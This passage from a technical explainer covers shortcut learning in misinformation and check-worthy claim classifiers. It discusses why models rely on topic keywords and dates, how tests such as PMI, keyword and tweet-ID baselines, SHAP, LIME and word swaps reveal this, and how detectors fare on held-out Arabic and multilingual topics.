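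The classifier relied on the keyword in the invented corpus because the content cue was weak. Real posts often contain much better evidence, and a careful reader can usually tell an opinion from a factual claim on any subject. Neural networks can still rely on the easier cue.

One reason is that training usually minimises the average error over all examples. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) explains that this favours a rule that works for the majority, even if it fails on a minority of exceptions. In the invented corpus, the keyword predicts the correct label for 8,000 posts and the wrong one for 2,000. A large network can memorise the exceptions one by one, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). It can then score perfectly on its training posts without learning to recognise a verifiable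 claim.

How much a network relies on a cue also depends on how easily it can extract the cue from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this the cue's availability and distinguishes it from predictivity, which is how reliably the cue indicates the label. The team built artificial data with two cues, which indicated the correct label 90 and 85 per cent of the time, and made the less reliable cue 64 times as large in the input. Because the cues were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have made some use of the less reliable one. The networks relied on it more than an ideal classifier would, and the excess was greater in deeper networks. In related tests, linear models showed relatively little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it.

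Topic words are probably highly available in this sense. A post about a pandemic may contain several of them, and a model can recognise each one separately. To recognise a verifiable claim, the model may have to combine the verb, the tense, any negation and the object of the sentence. This is an analogy, because Hermann and colleagues worked with artificial vectors and images.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved mathematically that an easy cue can suppress a harder one. In their model, each input is a long list of numbers, all either 1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither is any use on its own. The third number is the shortcut and matches the label in most examples. A small neural network trained on this data goes through two main stages:

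- At first, the network's reliance on the third number grows exponentially. The true pattern also begins to grow but starts far behind, because a single number influences the output directly while the pattern requires a combination.
- Soon the network classifies most examples confidently and correctly. Training changes the weights mainly in response to errors, and these examples no longer produce much error. The true pattern hardly grows any further.

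By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples where the shortcut works and zero where it fails. This happens even when the training set is large enough that the network would have learned the true pattern if there were no shortcut.

The proof applies only when exceptions become vanishingly rare as the lists get longer, so it does not cover a corpus like the invented one, where a fifth of the posts are exceptions. It is more relevant to an event whose posts nearly all share a label. In a simulation with 100 numbers per input and exceptions in 10 per cent of the examples, the shortcut still dominated. With more exceptions, the network eventually learned the true pattern as well but kept the shortcut in separate neurons.

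*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyzes the early part of training in a simplified model of a network. In this model, the network learns the spurious feature faster than the real one if the spurious feature's strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the real feature's strength. Here α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. For the invented corpus α is 0.8, so the network would learn the keyword faster if it were more than about 1.7 times as strong as the content cue.

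The usual training method can also produce a classifier that relies on a shortcut when a content cue predicts the label perfectly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports this in a case where the content cue is just as simple in form as the shortcut. Its explanation is that the method maximises the margin, the distance between the examples and the boundary separating the labels, and using both features can increase that distance.

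### More posts from the same source

Collecting more data does not help if the collection method stays the same. If the invented corpus had 10 million posts in the same proportions, the odds and the best classifier would be the same.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked this out for a biased collection process. Suppose a word is equally common in positive and negative examples across the language as a whole. Whenever collectors find a negative example with that word, they discard it with probability *r* and draw another. Out of 200 examples with the word, they keep all 100 positive ones but only 100 × (1 − *r*) of the negative ones, so the share of positive examples is 1/(2 − *r*). This share is one half with no bias and rises to 75 per cent if collectors discard two thirds of the negative examples, which matches the base rate of the pandemic posts in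 the invented corpus.

The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so a larger sample reduces random variation around the 75 per cent but brings the figure no closer to 50. A larger sample also makes smaller biases statistically detectable, so Gardner and colleagues expect more words to show a reliable link with a label as a dataset grows. Searching for posts about claims that fact-checkers have already debunked has much the same effect as deliberately discarding posts. To weaken the link between a word and a label, a developer has to change the mix of posts, for example by adding verifiable claims about other subjects.

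### When the topic is a fair cue

Gardner and colleagues go further and argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" should not count as evidence that a film review is positive, because a competent reader knows it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They accept that the word is useful if the only goal is to sort reviews accurately, but they are concerned with testing whether a machine understands language. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) extends the argument to some combinations of words, since a model that can exploit single words can exploit those too. Taken that far, the principle leaves a classifier very little it may legitimately use.

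Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that these correlations are not all alike. Suppose reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi. Both "pizza" and "amazing" will then correlate with positive reviews. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review would not change its sentiment, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would. People cannot detect this difference from the statistics alone, so Eisenstein concludes that they need to know something about the task to decide which correlations are dangerous. This is the more useful position for someone building a misinformation classifier, who needs to know whether a correlation will hold when the subject changes.

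By this test, topic is an unfair cue for verifiability, which does not depend on a claim's subject or importance. "The vaccine arrived on Monday" and "The sofa arrived on Monday" are equally verifiable. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and its academic partners had people label 5,571 sentences as claims or non-claims for *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018), they left importance out of the instructions because it is open to personal bias.

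Check-worthiness is different because its definition includes importance. Hyben and colleagues, for instance, count implications for health, safety or public policy as a reason to check a claim. "The ministry has closed forty clinics" is worth checking, while "The bowling club has closed its bar" usually is not, though both are verifiable. A classifier that ignored topic would therefore do worse at this task.

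*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) provides terms for this difference. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both for judging a review's sentiment. The word "not" is often necessary for recognising that one sentence contradicts another, but it is not sufficient.

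A pandemic's name has no bearing on whether a text contains a verifiable claim, so a model that detects such claims should ignore it. The name can affect whether a claim is worth checking, but its effect depends on the rest of the text. Adding "COVID-19" to a joke, for example, does not make the joke worth checking. A classifier may therefore use the topic to estimate a claim's importance, provided that it also checks whether the text contains a claim, a step the keyword rule omits.

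Even this legitimate use has limits because public interest changes. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga note that check-worthiness can vary with the topic and the audience, and that interest may fade or grow as a story develops. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) notes that check-worthiness has no generally accepted definition, so researchers often use their own. Hyben and colleagues give the discovery of a new COVID-19 variant in Europe as an example of a significant claim. A model trained on pandemic data might rank a routine report of a new variant above an urgent claim about a flood, although an editor today could well prioritize the flood claim.

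Judging whether a claim is true often requires knowing its subject. "Mosquitoes spread malaria" is true, and "Mosquitoes spread COVID-19" is false, so a system that knows the facts needs the name of the disease to tell them apart. A classifier that has only learned how often posts about each disease are labelled "false" uses the name only to estimate how likely that label is. Fact-checkers rated most of the COVID-19 claims they reviewed false, so labelling every such claim "false" would usually be right on their websites, but it would mislabel every true claim about the disease.

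## Finding the words that carry the label

A developer can find many topic shortcuts before training a classifier by checking which words and dates predict the labels in the corpus. After training, they can also delete or replace words in a post and see whether the prediction changes. These tests take little time, but each can miss a shortcut that another would catch.

### Measuring the link between one word and one label

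A common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(*w*, *y*) = log₂ [ p(*w*, *y*) / (p(*w*) × p(*y*)) ] = log₂ [ p(*y* | *w*) / p(*y*) ]

Here p(*y*) is the base rate of the label, and p(*y* | *w*) is the share of posts containing the word that carry the label. A PMI of 0 means the label is as common among posts with the word as it is overall, and a PMI of 1 means it is twice as common. In the invented corpus, 75 per cent of posts with the pandemic's name are verifiable, compared with 50 per cent overall, so the PMI is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58.

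Real corpora contain much stronger links. In TruthSeeker2023, the large set of tweets labelled from PolitiFact claims, 51.4 per cent of tweets are labelled "true" and 48.6 per cent "false". Thibault and colleagues counted 10,664 occurrences of "Biden" in it, 10,620 of them in false tweets. If each occurrence is a separate tweet, the PMI of "Biden" and "false" is log₂ (0.996/0.486), or 1.03. For "Trump", which appears mostly in true tweets, the PMI with "false" is −0.40.

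PMI does not account for how common a word is. A word that appears in only one tweet, a false one, has a PMI of 1.04 with "false", slightly higher than "Biden", which has thousands of examples. Developers therefore usually ignore words below some minimum count. They also add a small constant to the counts, because a word that never appears with a label has a PMI of minus infinity with that label. "Harris", for example, appears 2,584 times in TruthSeeker2023 but never in a true tweet.

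Nor does a high PMI show that a link is spurious. As Eisenstein argued, only someone who knows the task can judge that.

### A classifier that sees only 40 words

Thibault and colleagues tested how well a dataset's common words, taken together, predict its labels. They removed function words such as "the", kept the 40 most frequent remaining words, and trained a random forest on these words alone. They then compared its macro-F1 with that of random guessing in proportion to label frequency, which scores about 50 per cent when there are two labels. Forty words without their context are not enough to check a fact, so a score far above 50 per cent means that the vocabulary itself predicts the labels.

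In a second test, the random forest's only input was the date of each text or, for some tweet datasets, the first three digits of the tweet's ID, which depend on when the user posted it. The table lists every dataset that failed at least one test. A dash means there is no result, often because the dataset has no dates.

| Dataset | Texts | 40 words (macro-F1, %) | Date or tweet ID (macro-F1, %) |
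|---|---|---|---|
| IFND | Claims | 82.2 | – |
| MM-COVID | Claims | 77.1 | – |
| TruthSeeker2023 | Claims | 66.8 | – |
| Twitter16 | Claims | 66.4 | 95.9 |
| Twitter15 | Claims | 62.2 | 85.6 |
| CoAID | Claims | 60.9 | 48.3 |
| Rumors | Claims | 45.6 | 74.2 |
| MediaEval | Claims | – | 72.2 |
| ClaimsKG | Claims | 44.0 | 62.3 |
| FibVID | Claims | 53.3 | 62.2 |
| X-Fact | Claims | 45.8 | 61.5 |
| BanFakeNews | Articles | 91.8 | 98.3 |
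| ISOT Fake News | Articles | 91.8 | 87.7 |
| TI-CNN | Articles | 89.1 | 78.1 |
| BenjaminPoliticalNews | Articles | 72.2 | – |
| Celebrity | Articles | 64.0 | – |
| CT-FAN | Articles | 62.2 | – |

Six of 26 claim datasets and six of eight article datasets failed the keyword test. Seven of 15 claim datasets and three of four article datasets failed the date test. Every failing score is above 60, and every passing score is below 54. The mildest failures are three date scores just above 60, which Thibault and colleagues treat as little better than chance.

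In TruthSeeker2023, "vaccines", "pfizer", "immunity" and "michigan" consistently occur with the label "false", while "marijuana", "wealth" and "terrorism" always occur with "true". The tweets get their labels from a much smaller number of claims, so a word that appears in a few of those claims becomes associated with their labels. A model trained on these tweets could label "Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine comes as an injection" false because of the company's name.

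The words that predict the label are not always topic words. In IFND, the Indian dataset, "fact" appears 9,384 times, 99.8 per cent of them in false items. "Viral" is almost as concentrated in false items. IFND takes its false items from fact-checking columns, so "fact" probably comes from headlines that begin with "Fact check". A model that learned this association would recognise where an item came from, and would probably reject an accurate post that used the phrase. The overall score of 82.2 does not distinguish words that reflect an item's source from words that reflect its topic, so a developer still has to look at the individual words.

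A dataset can also pass this test and still contain spurious topical correlations. The random forest scored only 34.8 per cent on FaVIQ, where the two labels are almost equally common. Giving every claim the same label would score about 33 per cent, and the forest may have nearly done so because most claims contained few of the 40 words. Such a short list would not include the vocabulary of a small event, but a language model could still learn it.

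FakeCovid passed with a score of 49.9, but 94 per cent of its claims are false. Merging it with a more balanced collection on other subjects would make its topic words predict the label "false", so developers merging corpora should run the test on the combined data.

### What the date gives away

*The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany, 2021) introduced the idea of testing tweet IDs. Each ID encodes the time of posting. For tweets from the period covered by Twitter15 and Twitter16, the first two digits narrow the date to about four weeks and the first three to about three days. A random forest given only these digits should have scored about 25 per cent, the chance level for four labels.

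With three digits, it scored 90.8 on Twitter16, close to the 92.4 of the best published model, which took the tweets as input. On Twitter15 it scored 80.1, compared with 91.0 for the best model. Two digits were enough to identify the non-rumours in Twitter15 with an F1 of 99.4.

A text classifier isn't given the ID, but people write about different things at different times. Pelrine and colleagues found that no tweet mentioning "Clinton" or "Trump" was labelled "true" in either dataset. In Twitter15 none was labelled "false" either, so these names ruled out two of the four labels. In Twitter16, "Steve" predicted the label "false" almost perfectly because the dataset contained 12 exact copies and five near-copies of one false tweet about Steve Jobs.

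Dates can reveal events too small to affect the 40 most frequent words, which may explain why Rumors passed the keyword test but failed the date test. CoAID failed the keyword test and passed the date test, so a developer who ran only one test would have wrongly cleared one of these datasets.

A post's date can also predict its label for reasons unrelated to topic, for example if researchers collected the true posts a year after the false ones. To remove this link, Pelrine and colleagues suggest replacing the true tweets with others from about the same time as the false ones. They doubt that this would fix the keyword problem in Twitter16, because the false tweets would stay the same.

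Classifiers trained on PHEME, a collection of tweets about breaking news, can fail on new events even though a test of its tweet IDs gave a fairly reassuring result. Thibault and colleagues report neither a keyword nor a date score for PHEME, but Pelrine and colleagues tested the IDs. Three digits of the ID gave an F1 of 43.5 on the four labels, compared with 26.8 for random guessing, and they judged the problem much less serious than in Twitter16. They then trained language models to label rumours from the five largest events as true, false or unverified. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 87.7 when the training and test tweets came from the same events. When they trained it on four events and tested it on the Charlie Hebdo shooting, its score fell to 29.0.

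The other eight language models also did badly on the unseen event. BERT-Tiny, the smallest of them, had the best score, 36.5. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one run on one event, but Wu and Hooi also saw a large drop on unseen PHEME events.

PHEME's story-level verdicts may explain why the date test gave so little warning. A model can memorise a story's wording, but the date does not separate stories with different verdicts when they come from the same few days.

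### Claims that cannot be judged from the text

A classifier that reads only the text may also rely on shortcuts because the text often lacks the information needed to decide the label. Thibault and colleagues had eight people sort 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, about 42 from each, into those whose truth could be determined from the statement alone, those that needed a web search, and those that could not be settled even with one. A language model sorted another 8,700.

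All nine annotators found that at least half of the claims were impossible to judge without a search. For example, no one can check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing who the senator is. Another claim blamed rising COVID-19 case numbers on increased testing without specifying a place or time, and whether that is true could depend on the country and month.

Undecidable claims limit how well a classifier can score without shortcuts. Suppose half the claims in a dataset are undecidable and the two labels are equally common. A classifier that correctly judged every decidable claim and guessed the rest would be right 75 per cent of the time. To reach 90 per cent, another classifier would have to get at least 80 per cent of the undecidable claims right, most likely by using correlations specific to that dataset. A researcher who chose the model with the higher score would then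 be choosing the one that relied more on those correlations.

A model cannot learn a dataset's particular correlations without training on it. Thibault and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the claims in Twitter16 without training on the dataset or searching the web. It scored 55.8, far below the 95.9 scored by a random forest using only the tweet ID.

A search engine helps with some claims but leaves many undecidable. The team proposed that at least three quarters of a dataset's claims should be feasible to assess with a search, and only five of the 29 datasets met this standard: Climate-Fever, FaVIQ, FEVER, FEVEROUS and HoVer. The claims in FEVER, FEVEROUS and HoVer derive from Wikipedia, where statements usually name the people and places involved.

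The feasibility labels are uncertain. Pairs of annotators agreed on about 77 per cent of the claims, and a majority vote would not necessarily settle the others, because one annotator can be right that a claim is ambiguous when everyone else has missed its second plausible reading.

Thibault and colleagues have published their keyword, date and feasibility tests as a toolkit, but they warn that a favourable result does not make a dataset suitable for every use. They also recommend reading at least 25 random examples that a model got right and 25 that it got wrong. The correct answers matter too, since a shortcut may have produced them.

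### Deleting words from a post

The corpus tests show which shortcuts are available, but a trained model may not use them. The simplest way to check is to delete a word from a post and run the model again. If removing "Pfizer" from a post lowers the predicted probability of "false" from 90 to 40 per cent, the model was using the name.

A model may depend on the topic even if deleting a topic word does not change the probability it predicts. Posts about a pandemic often contain several topic words, and any one of them may be enough to produce the same prediction. Suppose a model predicts a probability of 0.9 for posts that contain "COVID-19", "vaccine" or both, and 0.5 for posts that contain neither. In a post with both words, deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.9, so a developer who deleted one word at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

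SHAP, a widely used explanation method, deals with this by considering combinations of words. It is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, describe how it works for text. The method treats each word as a player and averages the difference the word makes when added to every possible subset of the others:

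φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the post's *n* words that leaves out word *i*, and *f*(S) is the model's score when only the words in S are present. In the example, "COVID-19" adds 0.4 when it is alone and nothing when "vaccine" is already present, so its value is the average, 0.2. "Vaccine" also gets 0.2, and the two values add up to the whole difference between 0.5 and 0.9.

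An exact calculation for one word in a 20-word post would cover more than 500,000 subsets, so SHAP usually relies on approximations. LIME, another popular method, creates many copies of a post with random words deleted, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The words with the largest coefficients are the explanation. Because the deletions are random, repeated runs can give different explanations of the same prediction, an instability that Zia and Malik describe as well documented.

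Both methods share a weakness with simple deletion. A post with missing words can be ungrammatical and unlike anything in the training data, so a change in the score may partly reflect the broken sentence.

### How far to trust an explanation

In *Is it Fake?*, de Wet and Marivate (2021) applied LIME to classifiers of South African and American news and found that they relied on the presence and number of specific keywords without taking enough context into account. The classifiers were logistic regressions that received only weighted word frequencies, so their design already guaranteed that they would rely on words in isolation. LIME was still useful for showing which words mattered.

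The same simplicity makes logistic regression a good way to test explanation methods, because anyone can read its weights. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers trained one on articles from NELA-GT-2019, which gives each article the reliability rating of its news outlet. Accuracy fell from 84 to 74 per cent when the test articles came from outlets not in the training data, so the model had partly learned to recognise the outlets. Its weights confirmed this, since "tass", the name of the Russian news agency, had the third-largest weight, and "ap" and "natural news" were also in the top ten.

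SHAP almost entirely missed this shortcut. It ranked only one outlet name, "Tass", among the 50 most important terms, in 30th place. Many of the other terms were function words such as "the", which ranked only 6,557th by weight. Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP may be unsuitable for text.

That conclusion is too strong, because the two rankings measure different things. A weight shows how much a term matters when it is present, whereas the SHAP ranking averaged each term's contribution over all the articles. A rare outlet name can determine the label of the few articles that contain it and still have a low average, while a common word with a small weight can have a higher one. SHAP can also list the same word as the top evidence for opposite labels in different articles, a result that Bašić and colleagues observed and call impossible. The method compares a text with the average, so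 the absence of a word can count as evidence against the label it usually supports.

The name of a single event or outlet is usually rare, so a word ranking averaged over the whole dataset may hide it. A developer looking for topic shortcuts should instead examine the posts that contain the name.

Even a faithful explanation needs someone to interpret it. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) partly automates this by checking whether the most influential words are related in meaning to the predicted label. It also found that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether the model relied on relevant words. The method suits a label such as "negative", since "slow" and "sloppy" are recognisably negative words. It suits "false" or "verifiable" less well, because a statement on any subject can be either.

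The person interpreting the explanation also has to be able to read it. For Arabic, Urdu, Persian and Hebrew, Zia and Malik found that the usual plotting software drew the words in the wrong order or broke up their letters. When they ran text recognition on the default plot labels, at least 82 per cent of the characters came out wrong. A mid-2026 update to the software fixed the default display for Arabic and Persian, but broke a workaround that many developers used.

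### Swapping the topic and keeping the claim

A word-swap test replaces one topic word with another while leaving the form of the sentence unchanged. Unlike deletion, it produces a normal sentence. It also lets the developer decide in advance whether the label should change.

Take a classifier that learned to detect verifiable claims from the invented corpus and combines the two cues by Bayes' rule. The table shows the probability of "verifiable" that it would give to four sentences:

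| Sentence | COVID-19 | Measles |
|---|---|---|
| The city recorded 40 new ___ cases last week. | 86% | 22% |
| I am so tired of hearing about ___. | 60% | 7% |

The first sentence is verifiable and the second is an opinion, whichever disease they mention. A classifier that had learned to recognize verifiable claims would therefore give similar probabilities within each row. Instead, replacing COVID-19 with measles divides the odds by 21, while turning the factual report into an opinion divides them by only 4. The classifier produces a false positive on the COVID-19 opinion and a false negative on the measles report.

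Including the opinion also shows whether the classifier labels everything "verifiable". In a test with factual claims alone, such a classifier could score both versions of the claim at 95 per cent and appear to ignore the topic.

With a real classifier, some of the change in score could come from the replacement word rather than the change of topic. The name of a new disease may be missing from a language model's training data, which is why one CheckThat! team replaced "COVID-19" with "Ebola". A developer can estimate this effect by trying several familiar diseases and by making a swap that keeps the topic the same, such as "coronavirus" for "COVID-19". If that swap changes the score as much as "measles" does, the classifier is reacting more to the exact word than to the topic. A long post may also need several swaps at once, since "lockdown" and "vaccine" can still reveal the topic after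 the disease name has changed.

Swaps are harder to use with veracity classifiers because a new topic can change whether the claim is true, as when "COVID-19" replaces "malaria" in the claim about mosquitoes. The tester needs pairs with the same veracity, such as "Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine comes as an injection" and "The tetanus vaccine comes as an injection". In a test of check-worthiness, editors would have to decide whether both versions matter equally to the public.

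A classifier can pass a synonym-swap test and still depend on irrelevant words. Tung and colleagues examined a BERT-based classifier of Amazon reviews that had correctly labelled a review negative. According to LIME, the most influential words included "back", "through" and "anything". Deleting some of the influential words changed the prediction to positive, although the review still included the complaint that the book was too slow. Adding "back", "through" and "anything" to a positive review changed its prediction to negative. But replacing ten of the highlighted words in the original review with synonyms did not change the prediction.

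## Claim detectors tested on topics they were not trained on

Word-swap tests measure how a detector responds to particular words. To estimate how well it will work when a new story breaks, researchers can test it on topics held out of its training data. Abumansour and Zubiaga (2023), in *Check-worthy claim detection across topics for automated fact-checking*, were to their knowledge the first to run a held-out-topic test for check-worthy claims.

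### Fourteen Arabic topics held out in turn

Abumansour and Zubiaga combined the Arabic tweets from the 2020 and 2021 CheckThat! contests and merged four overlapping pandemic topics into one, which left 8,100 tweets on 14 topics. The pandemic has 2,000 tweets and most other topics have 500, but events in the Gulf have 347 and events in the United States have 253. Overall, 28.4 per cent of the tweets are check-worthy. The share is 3 per cent for the boycott of Qatar and 5 per cent for feminists, and it exceeds half only for Turkey's intervention in Syria.

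For each topic, the pair fine-tuned AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, on the other 13 topics and had it rank that topic's tweets. They held back 200 tweets per topic from the test for a later experiment, so most tests used 300. The last column of the table shows the score after they added those 200 tweets to the training data.

| Held-out topic | Precision | Recall | Average precision | Average precision with 200 tweets added |
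|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey's intervention in Syria | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| COVID-19 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.683 | 0.710 |
| Events in the USA | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.671 | 0.855 |
| Events in Libya | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.656 | 0.735 |
| Houthis in Yemen | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.647 | 0.694 |
| "Deal of the century" | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.641 | 0.688 |
| Protests in Lebanon | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.598 | 0.600 |
| Algeria | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.565 | 0.640 |
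| Sudan and normalisation | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.564 | 0.847 |
| Events in the Gulf | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.543 | 0.647 |
| Boycott of Qatar | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.417 | 0.573 |
| Waseem Youssef (religious views) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.400 | 0.466 |
| The Bidoon in Kuwait | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.264 | 0.372 |
| Feminists | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.247 | 0.380 |
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.546 | 0.647 |

Abumansour and Zubiaga suggest that the detector did best on Turkey and Syria because it had trained on similar conflicts in Yemen and Libya, and worst on feminists because most of the other topics are political. They also used a language model to measure how similar the topics are. Feminists and the Bidoon, a social group in Kuwait, were unlike many of the others, which fits their explanation. But the Qatar boycott was fairly similar to every other topic and was still hard for the detector. COVID-19 doesn't fit well either, because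 it is the only health topic in the list and the detector did second best on it.

The precision and recall columns show both false positives and false negatives. On the Qatar boycott, the detector found every check-worthy tweet, but three quarters of the tweets it flagged were not check-worthy. On Sudan, most of its flags were correct, but it missed 62 per cent of the check-worthy tweets.

A topical shortcut could have contributed to the false positives on Qatar. The training data still included the Gulf topic, which covers the reconciliation between Saudi Arabia and Qatar. If tweets naming Qatar were often check-worthy in that topic, the detector could have applied the same association to the boycott topic, where such tweets are rarely check-worthy. Replacing "Qatar" with another country's name in the test tweets would be a simple way to check this.

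### Why rare claims lower the scores

Low precision on the Qatar boycott does not mean that the detector was unusually careless there. Precision depends on the base rate *p*, the recall *r*, and the false positive rate *f*, which is the share of tweets without the property that the detector wrongly flags:

precision = *rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

If the test tweets have the same base rate as the whole topic, a precision of 0.24 on Qatar corresponds to a false positive rate of about 10 per cent. On Turkey and Syria, where more than half the tweets are check-worthy, a precision of 0.76 corresponds to a false positive rate of at least 25 per cent. On that assumption, the detector was more than twice as likely to flag a tweet that was not check-worthy when it was about Syria as when it was about the boycott, even though its precision on Syria was three times as high.

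The same arithmetic explains the low precision on feminists. On Syria, the detector had a recall of roughly 0.79 and a false positive rate of roughly 25 per cent. At those rates, its precision would be only 0.14 on a topic where 5 per cent of the tweets are check-worthy. Its actual precision on feminists was 0.12. The recall of 0.31 is stronger evidence of a problem, because a low base rate does not reduce recall as it does precision. But the topic has only about 25 check-worthy tweets, of which perhaps 15 were in the test, so detecting one more would have raised recall by about seven points.

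Average precision has a similar problem, since a random order scores roughly the base rate, which is the share of tweets that are check-worthy. That share is about 0.05 for feminists and over 0.5 for Turkey and Syria. The detector's lowest score, 0.247 on feminists, was about five times chance, while its highest, 0.754 on Turkey and Syria, was less than one and a half times chance. The difference between the scores reflects how common check-worthy tweets are as much as how well the detector handles each topic.

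Abumansour and Zubiaga write that they averaged the score over both labels, check-worthy and not check-worthy, but the published figures seem to describe the check-worthy tweets alone. On feminists, 95 per cent of tweets are labelled not check-worthy, so if the score were averaged over both labels, even the worst possible ranking would have scored well above 0.247. The comparison with chance therefore assumes that the figures cover only check-worthy tweets.

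### Labelling 200 tweets on the new topic

The last column of the table avoids the base-rate problem because it compares results on the same test tweets. Adding 200 labelled tweets from the new topic raised the mean from 0.546 to 0.647, and all 14 topics improved. The training data already contained thousands of tweets, so the gain probably comes from the new tweets' topic rather than their number. The gain is a reasonable estimate of how much lower this detector scores on an unfamiliar topic.

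The gain was 28 points on Sudan but almost zero on the protests in Lebanon. The 18-point gain on events in the USA is less certain than it looks, because taking 200 of the 253 tweets left only 53 for the test. Abumansour and Zubiaga also tried adding 50, 100 or 150 tweets. Adding 50 gave clearly the worst results, and adding 200 gave the best.

Most fact-checking organisations can afford to label 200 posts, but when few posts on a topic are check-worthy, a random sample of that size contains few useful examples. For the Qatar boycott, about six of the 200 posts would be check-worthy.

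The pair tried to stretch the 200 tweets further by generating synthetic ones from them, in three ways:

- Translating each tweet into English and back gave a mean of 0.648.
- Replacing 30 per cent of the words with others that AraBERT considered plausible gave 0.658.
- Having a language model write new tweets gave 0.641.

The best of these is only about one point above the 0.647 for the real tweets alone, and the last is slightly below it. The 200 real tweets therefore account for almost all of the paper's headline improvement of 11 points. Word replacement raised the score by 14 points on events in the Gulf and lowered it by 11 on the Bidoon, but much of that variation could be chance because there were so few test tweets per topic.

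### Introducing a new topic gradually

Abumansour and Zubiaga (2024), in *Supporting Automated Fact-checking across Topics*, improved results with the same 200 tweets by training in stages. The first stage uses fewer than ten of the new tweets alongside a large batch from the other 13 topics. Later stages use more and more of the new tweets, and the last uses only those. The better version of the method also orders the tweets from the other topics by similarity to the new topic, starting with the least similar.

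With six stages, this raised the mean from 0.647 to 0.734. Scores rose on eleven topics, stayed the same on COVID-19 and Algeria, and fell from 0.372 to 0.307 on the Bidoon. Each result is an average over five runs. The pair tried four ways of dividing the tweets with five different numbers of stages, and with ten stages, three of the four fell below the old baseline. If they chose the best combination by its test score, 0.734 is somewhat optimistic.

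The largest gain was on the protests in Lebanon, from 0.600 to 0.921. To explain it, Abumansour and Zubiaga looked at 31 check-worthy tweets that the older model had missed and the new one found. Twenty-nine contained the word "Lebanon" or the hashtag "Lebanon is rising up". They conclude that gradual training helped the model focus on the word "Lebanon".

This is only weak evidence that the model relies on a keyword. Most tweets about protests in Lebanon presumably mention Lebanon, whether or not they are check-worthy, and the paper does not count how many of the other tweets contain the word. A word that appears in every tweet also could not improve the ranking, because raising every score by the same amount would not change the order. The analysis of the Bidoon is evidence against reliance on a keyword, since every check-worthy tweet that the model missed contained "Bidoon". Abumansour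 and Zubiaga attribute these misses to the word's other meaning in Arabic, "without".

Because average precision depends only on the order of tweets, the held-out-topic scores can also miss a topical bias. Suppose a detector has learned that tweets about Syria are usually check-worthy and raises all their scores by the same amount. Average precision within the Syrian topic would not change, but in a mixed stream the increase would push opinions about Syria above factual claims on other subjects. Ranking the tweets from all 14 topics in one list would expose the problem, but neither paper does this.

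### Topics shared across languages and local topics

In *Multilingual Detection of Check-Worthy Claims using World Languages and Adapter Fusion*, Schlicht, Flek and Rosso (2023) compared subjects that people discuss in many languages with local ones. They trained detectors on English, Arabic and Spanish tweets from the 2021 and 2022 CheckThat! contests. To do this, they trained adapters, which are small networks inserted into a language model, and left the model itself unchanged.

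To sort the test tweets by subject, they translated everything into English and ran a topic model, which groups texts with similar content. They called a topic global if it appeared in all three training languages. They then took the test tweets that fitted none of the topics from the training data, grouped those again, and called a topic local if it appeared in only one language. Testing on the local tweets is therefore close to testing on held-out topics, although the training data may contain similar tweets that the topic model failed to group.

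Three sets of tweets have results for both kinds of topic. The table gives F1 for the version with one adapter trained on all three languages, averaged over two language models.

| Test tweets | F1, global (%) | F1, local (%) | Check-worthy, global (%) | Check-worthy, local (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, 2021 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 43.1 | 42.5 |
| Spanish, 2022 | 77.3 | 61.7 | 23.0 | 12.4 |
| Dutch, 2022 | 45.1 | 38.5 | 56.3 | 46.7 |

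The detector did worse on local topics in every comparison. The Arabic comparison is the most informative because check-worthy tweets are about equally common in the local and global sets, so the ten-point drop must have another cause. In Spanish, they are only about half as common in the local set, which would lower F1 by itself. The local Dutch set has just 15 tweets.

Some of the errors seem to come from missing background knowledge. The detectors failed to flag a Turkish tweet asking why the state pays for cosmetic treatment for ministers' families but not for children with the disease SMA. A reader needs to know that SMA treatment is a public controversy in Turkey to see why the claim matters, so even a detector that ignored topic words completely would miss it.

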